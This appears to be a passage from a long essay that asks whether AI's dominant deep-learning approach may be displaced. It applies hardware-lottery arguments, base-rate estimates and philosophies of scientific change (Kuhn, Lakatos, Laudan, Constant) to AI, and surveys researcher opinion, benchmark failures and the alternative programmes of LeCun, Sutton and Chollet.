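Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They needed many simple calculations done in parallel, but for decades standard computers did calculations one at a time. Demand from gamers then funded the development of graphics chips, which could do many calculations at once.

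Hooker also warned that the lottery is becoming harder to escape, because companies now design chips specifically for neural networks. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second when it multiplies large grids of 16-bit numbers, which is most of what a transformer needs. For more general arithmetic, the figure is about 67 trillion. A new method that can't use grid multiplication therefore gets about one-fifteenth as many operations per second from the same chip, and it also lacks the software that engineers have spent years tuning for neural networks.

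This holds back some alternatives more than others. It probably affects brain emulation most, since the chip estimate for a human brain used the slower figure, and chips that imitate neurons are still rare. Adding processors does little for logic solvers because their steps depend on one another. A better chip might help, but much of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck has little to do with chips, since Cyc's staff spent their time working out what to write.

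Symbolic AI has also had suitable hardware. Digital computers suited it from the 1960s, and in the 1980s companies built Lisp machines especially for it, but it declined anyway. A promising method need not wait indefinitely for a suitable chip, since Google designed and installed its first chip for neural networks in about 15 months. A rival to deep learning would first have to show on existing hardware that it justified the expense of a new chip, as neural networks did with two graphics cards in 2012.

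### How likely another change is

The past gives a rough estimate of how soon AI might change its main approach again. Suppose that changes happen at random, at a constant average rate, and that there have been k of them in the 70 years since 1956. The chance of at least one more in the next five years is then

1 − e^(−5k/70)

This gives an estimate of 13% if we count two changes, the turn to symbolic AI and the later return to learning. Counting the statistical turn, the return of neural networks and the move to transformers as separate changes brings the total to four and raises the estimate to 25%.

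A symbolic rival would also need the change to go in the right direction. On most counts, only one past change led towards less learning, which was the turn to symbolic AI in the 1960s. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be of a certain kind as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of past cases of that kind and n is the number of all past cases. One in four gives 2/6, or 33%. Multiplying this by the 25% chance of any change gives about 8% for a change towards less learning within five years. Other ways of counting give different results.

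| What counts as a change | Number | Chance of another in five years | Chance that it leads to less learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the move from rules to learning | 1 | 7% | 33% | 2% |
| The turn to symbolic AI and the return to learning | 2 | 13% | 50% | 7% |
| The moves to statistics, deep learning and transformers | 3 | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| The same three and the turn to symbolic AI | 4 | 25% | 33% | 8% |
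| The same four, expert systems, and language models trained by reinforcement to reason | 6 | 35% | 25% | 9% |

Leaving out the turn to symbolic AI is defensible, because neural networks had never been the main approach of the field that McCarthy named. Leaving it out lowers the result from 8% to 4%. Dividing the history into more changes raises the estimated chance of another but lowers the share of them that led to less learning, so the final column varies less than the others.

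These figures look more exact than they are. If there have been two changes in 70 years, the true average could plausibly be anything from one every 200 years to one every 11, which would put the chance of another within five years between about 3% and 36%. Laplace's rule also starts by assuming that every proportion is equally likely. With so few cases, that assumption strongly affects the result, and it is the only reason a history with no moves towards less learning can still give 33%.

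The constant rate is doubtful too, because far more people and money go into AI now than in 1970. If changes depend on the amount of research rather than the number of years, and research has grown by about 10% a year, the next five years will contain about 65% as much research as the previous 70. Two past changes would then imply a 73% chance of another. But the dates of past changes give this version little support, because it implies that half of all AI research has been done since about 2019, and most of the changes happened earlier. The enormous sums companies have spent on chips and software for the current approach may also slow the next change.

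The direction of the next change is easier to judge from particular circumstances than from Laplace's rule. AI turned away from learning in the 1960s, when it had little data, slow computers and no way to train neural networks with several layers, and none of that is true now. Several of the best-known critics of language models also want a different kind of learning. In a January 2026 Financial Times interview quoted in *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, LeCun, who had left Meta to launch a start-up, said that "intelligence really is about learning". Sutton takes a similar view. Researchers who expect symbolic AI to be needed may only want to add it to neural networks, and a change to such hybrids might not reduce the amount of learning.

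## What theories of scientific change imply about another shift

Counting past changes gives a rough rate but doesn't explain why they happened. Philosophers and historians of science have tried to work out, mostly from examples in physics and chemistry, why researchers give up an approach that used to succeed. Their theories suggest warning signs to look for in AI, but they may explain changes in how people build machines less well than changes in theories about nature.

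### Kuhn's account

In "The Structure of Scientific Revolutions" (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, the model achievements, methods and standards that a research community shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm supplies puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving normal science. Scientists repeatedly fail to solve some puzzles, which he called anomalies. If they lose confidence that the paradigm can solve the most worrying anomalies, the field is in crisis, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

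Newton's physics shows how this works. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's laws implied. Astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune there in 1846. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was also shifting about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than the pull of the known planets could explain. Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to predict Neptune, proposed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. Physicists kept Newton's theory anyway. Their confidence weakened around 1900, mostly because they could not detect the ether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet.

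Nobody could have known in advance that the anomalies in Uranus's orbit would come to strongly support Newton's theory while those in Mercury's would count against it. Critics of deep learning face the same difficulty, because a failure that looks fundamental may disappear with the next model.

### Whether AI has paradigms

Cristianini (2014) applied Kuhn's ideas to AI's move towards data-driven methods by studying papers from the field's longest-running conference series. He argues that a research community passes on its values largely through success stories, from which newcomers learn what good questions and answers look like. On this view, the paradigm changes when the stories change. Students of expert systems learned about MYCIN, whose rules a doctor could read. The standard story in deep learning is the 2012 ImageNet contest, where the only measure was the error rate.

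Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies four paradigms since the late 1960s and explains what held each one back.

| Paradigm | Where knowledge comes from | Model achievement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Human experts | If-then rules | Getting knowledge out of experts |
| Machine learning | Databases as well | Rules or networks found in data | People had to choose and label the relevant features |
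| Deep learning | Raw images, text and sound as well | Deep neural networks | Each application needed its own system |
| General intelligence | Almost everything | Pre-trained deep networks | Common sense, as of 2023 |

Dhar's last two paradigms both use deep neural networks, and each paradigm adds sources of knowledge to the one before. This looks more like steady expansion than a series of revolutions. The only clear break is between rules that people write and models that a computer fits to data.

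Kuhn's paradigms replace one another, while engineering methods can coexist. *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking* (2020) raises this objection to calling programming styles "paradigms" in Kuhn's sense. The objection also applies to AI, since a chip company can use a neural network to write code and a SAT solver to check a circuit.

Even the arrival of deep learning fits Kuhn's pattern badly. Kriegler (2022), in *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, concludes that deep learning cannot fully constitute a paradigm for that field, and observes that vision researchers were eager to accept it. Kuhn expected strong resistance from people who had built careers on the old approach. Some resisted in 2012, but most contest entrants switched within a year. There was also no obvious crisis beforehand. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes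 the shift as largely unexpected, because most machine learning researchers considered deep networks impractical and inelegant.

Kuhn's terms describe AI's research communities better than they predict what those communities will do. Vision researchers changed methods without a crisis because a rival method scored much better, and expert systems collapsed commercially without a rival. Even if deep learning is not in crisis in 2026, it could still be displaced by a better method or collapse commercially.

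### Progress as a test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell whether scientists are right to keep an approach that has run into trouble. He judged research programmes, each a series of theories that share central claims, which he called the hard core. When a prediction fails, researchers usually protect the hard core and change a secondary assumption, as astronomers did when they kept Newton's laws and proposed another planet, Neptune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought this was legitimate in a progressive programme, one whose changes lead to surprising new predictions, some of which come true. A programme is degenerating if its changes only explain away failures or its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's model of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's laws to predict the return of a comet.

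The hard core of deep learning is roughly that general ability comes from training large neural networks, and that more data and computing power make them better. Its closest equivalent to Halley's comet is the scaling law, a formula for how a language model's error falls as the computing power C used in training rises:

L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L₀ is the error that no amount of computing power would remove, and a and b come from measurements on small models. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers found values of b around 0.05, so ten times as much computing power removes about 11% of the avoidable error. In 2023, the company reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

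Deep learning faced a harder test when the gains from larger models seemed to slow. In 2025 the AI researcher Stuart Russell said that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued about a year earlier, according to TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*. Developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. In Lakatos's terms, they changed the secondary assumptions and kept the hard core. The change would have been degenerating if it had served only to excuse the slowdown, but it led to gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and the proofs of autumn 2026. Deep learning was therefore clearly progressive in these two years, although the scaling law predicts error on text and could not have predicted which theorems a model would prove.

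Cyc fails the same test, because it never began to learn by reading as Lenat predicted. Planners and logic solvers are harder to judge because their developers make no claim about intelligence in general. They are progressive within formal problems, partly because language models now improve their code. Brain emulation has done well as neuroscience, correctly predicting what makes a fly feed, but it has not yet led to a successful prediction about useful AI.

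Hybrid systems have had many successes, but it is hard to decide which research programme deserves credit for them. Lakatos gave special weight to predictions that rival programmes did not make. Many deep learning researchers also expected models to do better with a proof checker or a compiler, so those successes don't favour the hybrid programme over its rival. The Tower of Hanoi experiment is stronger evidence for the hybrid programme, because only the hybrid could solve a larger puzzle than those it had trained on.

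Lakatos held that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no deadline for it to do so. The history of neural networks supports him. Copernicus's astronomy also survived for almost three centuries before astronomers first measured, in 1838, the small yearly shifts in the positions of stars that it predicted. A defender of Cyc could ask for the same patience, because Lakatos's test can show that a programme is doing badly now but not that it will never recover.

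### Laudan's count of solved problems

Larry Laudan proposed a more practical measure in "Progress and Its Problems" (1977). He called his unit a research tradition, an idea that PhilPapers' *Research programs* describes as a later relative of Lakatos's. In simplified form:

effectiveness = weight of problems solved − weight of anomalies − weight of conceptual problems

A conceptual problem is a contradiction or obscurity in the approach itself, such as the difficulty of explaining what a network's parameters mean. Laudan defines an anomaly more strictly than Kuhn does. In his view, an unsolved problem becomes an anomaly for a tradition, and counts against it, only when a rival solves it.

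Laudan's account suits engineering well because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an approach is true. He gave no numerical weights, but deep learning leads under almost any reasonable choice of them, since the same models do mathematics, programming and language. The order changes for someone who cares mainly about guarantees, such as a chip designer, who would rank SAT solvers first.

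Laudan also distinguished accepting a research tradition from pursuing it. People should rely on the tradition that solves the most problems now, but researchers may sensibly work on a weaker one if it is improving quickly. In most of AI, deep learning currently solves the most problems and is also improving fastest. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, for example, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The case for pursuing brain emulation is stronger than the case for relying on it, because whole-brain models have only recently begun to predict behaviour and few people work on them.

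### Were past theories usually wrong?

Laudan is also known for his 1981 list of theories that worked well but turned out to be false. It included phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release, and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat. He guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms do not. Philosophers call the resulting argument the pessimistic induction: most successful theories of the past were false, so today's probably are too.

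The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets out the main replies. Nobody knows how to count theories, so there is little basis for the ratio of six to one. The argument also leaves out the evidence for current theories, which is far better than the evidence for, for example, the medieval spheres that carried the planets. The most influential reply is that the parts responsible for a theory's success often survive. Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light was a vibration in the ether. Physicists gave up the ether, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism reproduced Fresnel's equations.

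The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that this reply is too easy. He argues that philosophers use today's theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it work, so the two sets of parts are bound to match. Stathis Psillos answers that historians can identify what made an old theory work without considering what replaced it.

Stanford (2006) argues that scientists have repeatedly chosen the best theory they could think of, only for a later generation to accept one that the earlier evidence supported equally well but nobody had conceived. Today's theories, on this argument, probably have unconceived alternatives too. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, denies that this is a new threat to realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true, arguing that if the successful parts of a theory survive, it matters little whether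 anyone had imagined its successor. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, defends Stanford, arguing that unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does.

### From true theories to useful methods

The pessimistic induction does not carry over directly to AI. If there is no caloric, the caloric theory was always false, but a method that has been improved on was still useful and may remain so. Engineers still use Newton's laws to plan most space flights. The chess engine Stockfish replaced its hand-written formula for judging positions with a neural network but kept alpha-beta search. Deep learning is also not a single claim about the world that an experiment could refute.

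A weaker version of the argument does apply. The best method of one period has often been replaced by a better one, and the argument relies only on how often this happens, not on whether any method is true. The reply that parts of a replaced theory can survive also applies. Backpropagation and graphics chips survived the move to transformers, so much of today's deep learning could survive another change.

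Stanford's argument applies to AI more easily, because it takes only one better method to overtake the current one, and the number of possible methods is enormous. However, it gives no support to symbolic AI, hybrids or brain emulation, because it concerns alternatives that nobody has thought of, and people conceived all three decades ago. AI's history also differs from his examples, since most of the methods that became dominant were already known.

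A neglected method could still win, but its supporters would need to explain what has held it back and why that obstacle will disappear. Neural networks gained from more data and better hardware. Hand-written knowledge has become easier to produce, but only because of deep learning.

### Replacement before failure

Technologies can also be replaced while they are still improving. In "The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution" (1980), the historian Edward Constant studied how jet engines replaced propellers. He introduced the term "presumptive anomaly" for a case in which a system still works well, but science gives engineers reason to think that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different system will do much better.

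The problem with propellers was the speed of their tips. A tip moves forward with the aircraft and round with the blade, so its speed through the air is

√(v² + (πDn)²)

where v is the aircraft's speed, D the propeller's diameter and n the number of turns a second. If a three-metre propeller turns 25 times a second on an aircraft flying at 360 km/h (100 metres a second), its tips move at about 256 metres a second. At 720 km/h they reach 309, which is faster than sound at an altitude of 10 km. Shock waves then form and waste much of the engine's power. Aerodynamic research in the 1920s suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly fast enough for this to matter. In April 1939 a German propeller aircraft set a speed record of 755 km/h, which no other piston-engined aircraft broke for 30 years. The first jet aircraft flew that August.

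The scaling law is the best reason to think deep learning may have a similar limit. If the law's exponent, b, is 0.05, halving the avoidable error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing. Reinforcement learning may be approaching a limit too. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a critical forum post, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

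These figures are a good argument against relying on computing power alone, but they assume that methods stay the same. Better algorithms can produce the same result with less computing, and small reductions in error at predicting text have sometimes come with large gains in ability. METR's time horizons kept doubling in 2026 without anything like a millionfold increase in electricity.

Constant's engineers also had an alternative that avoided the limit, because a jet engine has no propeller tips. Hand-written knowledge avoids the cost of training but is limited even more by the human labour it requires. A brain uses only about 20 watts, but a software copy would not be as efficient. Schons estimates that a human emulation would need 20,000 H100 chips. At full load, these would draw about 14 million watts. Of the alternatives, these limits most favour a form of learning that needs less data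 or electricity.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Kuhn thought that open discontent and arguments about fundamentals were signs of crisis. The most cited evidence of discontent in AI is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, 67% from people mainly in academia and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

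Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to artificial general intelligence, 76% of those who answered considered this unlikely or very unlikely. News reports often changed the wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the question as being about large language models, and Scientific American presented it as being about neural networks alone. Someone who expects a new kind of neural network to succeed could also answer "unlikely", so the result is evidence of doubt about scaling, but not of support for symbolic AI.

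In a separate question about symbolic AI, AAAI asked respondents to estimate the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered put it at 50% or more. But only slightly over 55% of respondents took part in the reasoning section, so those who gave that answer number about 160, or a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. An agent that spends nearly all its computing on a neural network but depends on Lean to check every proof could count as 1% symbolic or 50%. Of those who took part in the section, 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important, which suggests that most of them wanted to add to deep learning rather than abandon it.

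AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* warns in its section on hype that people with strong views may have been more likely to take part, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. About a third of respondents answered the questions on hype. Of those, 79% disagreed that the public perception of AI matches reality, and 74% said hype drives the direction of research. These figures show discontent mostly with how people talk about AI and fund it.

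The survey also predates the results of late 2025 and 2026, and a repeat might give different answers. In Kuhn's account, a crisis begins when researchers lose confidence because old puzzles remain unsolved, but many of the respondents' reasons for doubt have since weakened.

### Where the anomalies stand

AI systems' failures can disappear quickly. In 2023 Dhar reported that ChatGPT misunderstood the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", taking "it" to mean the trophy. Later models get such sentences right. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the AAAI panel named in 2025, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. The table adds three other common criticisms and applies Laudan's test of whether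 a rival has solved each problem.

| Weakness | Position in late 2026 | Has a system without learning solved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Much reduced; Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many formal tasks as the best planner | Yes, for formal problems, sometimes with proof that a plan is the shortest |
| Continual learning | Open; a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training | No; Cyc could add a fact at once, but people had to supply it |
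| Memory of events | Partly solved with saved notes and preserved reasoning | Partly; a database stores events but does not judge which ones matter |
| Working out causes by acting | Nearly solved in the ARC-AGI-3 games, less clear in the physical world | No |
| Learning from little data | Open; language models still need far more text than people | Only where a short rule fits, as in some ARC puzzles |
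| Open-ended judgement | Open; METR found none of the models' evaluation designs useful | No |
| Reliability on easy tasks | Improving, with most remaining errors in vision | Yes for exact text tasks, no for photographs |

Most of the open problems are not anomalies in Laudan's sense, because no rival has solved them either. A living brain handles most of them, so a faithful emulation should too, but nobody has built one. When a symbolic program can solve a problem, a frontier model can often call that program as a tool.

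### Humanity's First Exam

Critics often question the reliability of models that can prove theorems by pointing to their absurd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mistakes still are. Its 544 questions are easy to explain, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in families of four close variants, and at least one earlier model had failed every question. Four people tried one question from each candidate family, and the researchers kept the family only if at least three of them answered correctly.

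Each model attempted every question six times, without tools. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. A stricter measure is the chance of getting all four variants of a question right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. If Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, that chance would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Its actual score was 92.4%, because it made most of its errors on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. The top five models averaged 85.8%.

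About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its strict score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. Only 8% of wrong answers were of the kind one would expect from a system that relies on remembered patterns, where a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed.

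People answered the selected questions correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single attempt. Nobody asked them to repeat the questions, so there is no human score for the strict measure. People did best on pictures and worse on logic, while the models did the opposite.

The exam is good evidence that models are still less reliable at vision than at reasoning, but it is weak evidence of a crisis, partly because newer models make fewer of these mistakes. On the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher. So far the mistakes look more like the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, which Newton's theory could explain, than the one in Mercury's, which required a new theory. Vision is also the worst area for symbolic AI to challenge deep learning, since hand-written programs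 struggled with photographs for decades.

### The changes that LeCun, Sutton and Chollet want

Some well-known researchers expect a new approach to replace today's language models. If they are right, a historian might count the new approach as another paradigm. Whether it would help symbolic AI depends on what those researchers want to keep from today's models.

Yann LeCun thinks that predicting words is a poor way to learn about the physical world, because most of what a child or an animal knows comes from watching and acting. Predicting every pixel of a video doesn't work well either, since details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and irrelevant. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, E, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network, P, uses that list to predict the description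 of a hidden part. Training reduces the difference

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, and E′ is a slowly updated copy of E. The system could cheat by giving everything the same description, which would make the difference zero. Updating E′ slowly, without applying gradient descent to it directly, helps to prevent this.

If such a network also takes actions as input, it becomes a world model that predicts the result of each action. A robot can then search for actions whose predicted result is close to its goal. In 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta, a team there trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The planning uses search, as a classical planner does, but gradient descent produces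 both the descriptions and the predictions, so LeCun's proposed replacement for language models is still a kind of deep learning.

Richard Sutton wants more learning than current models do. He objects that they mostly learn from human text before release and then stop, while an animal keeps learning from what happens to it. His preferred method is reinforcement learning that never ends. An agent in situation s keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward it can expect from then on, and corrects it after every step:

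V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, γ reduces the value of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent expects 10 points, receives none, and reaches a situation from which it expects 14. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, it raises its earlier estimate to 10.4. In Sutton's proposed design, OaK (Options and Knowledge), the agent would also discover useful skills for itself, learn what each one leads to, and plan with them.

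Standard deep learning has trouble learning many tasks in sequence. Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve. They largely prevented the decline with a small change to backpropagation, which was to reset a few rarely used units at a time. Sutton's design leaves even less room for hand-written knowledge than today's language models do.

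François Chollet's plan gives symbolic programs the largest role. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many it already has. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop, his ARC Prize co-founder, launched Ndea to work on program synthesis, which means using a few examples of a new problem to search for a program that solves it. The system would save useful pieces of programs and reuse them, so it would get better at learning over time. It would store much of its knowledge in explicit programs that a person could in principle read.

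Chollet's plan is a hybrid because blind search would be hopeless, so he wants a neural network to suggest which programs to try. Many of the leading ARC-AGI-2 systems of 2026 are already broadly similar, but they use large language models to write the candidate programs. Chollet would prefer a system that needs much less training and can build up its own library. To rival deep learning without using it, such a system would also have to replace the network that guides the search, a job that AlexNot's hand-written detectors have so far done much less well.
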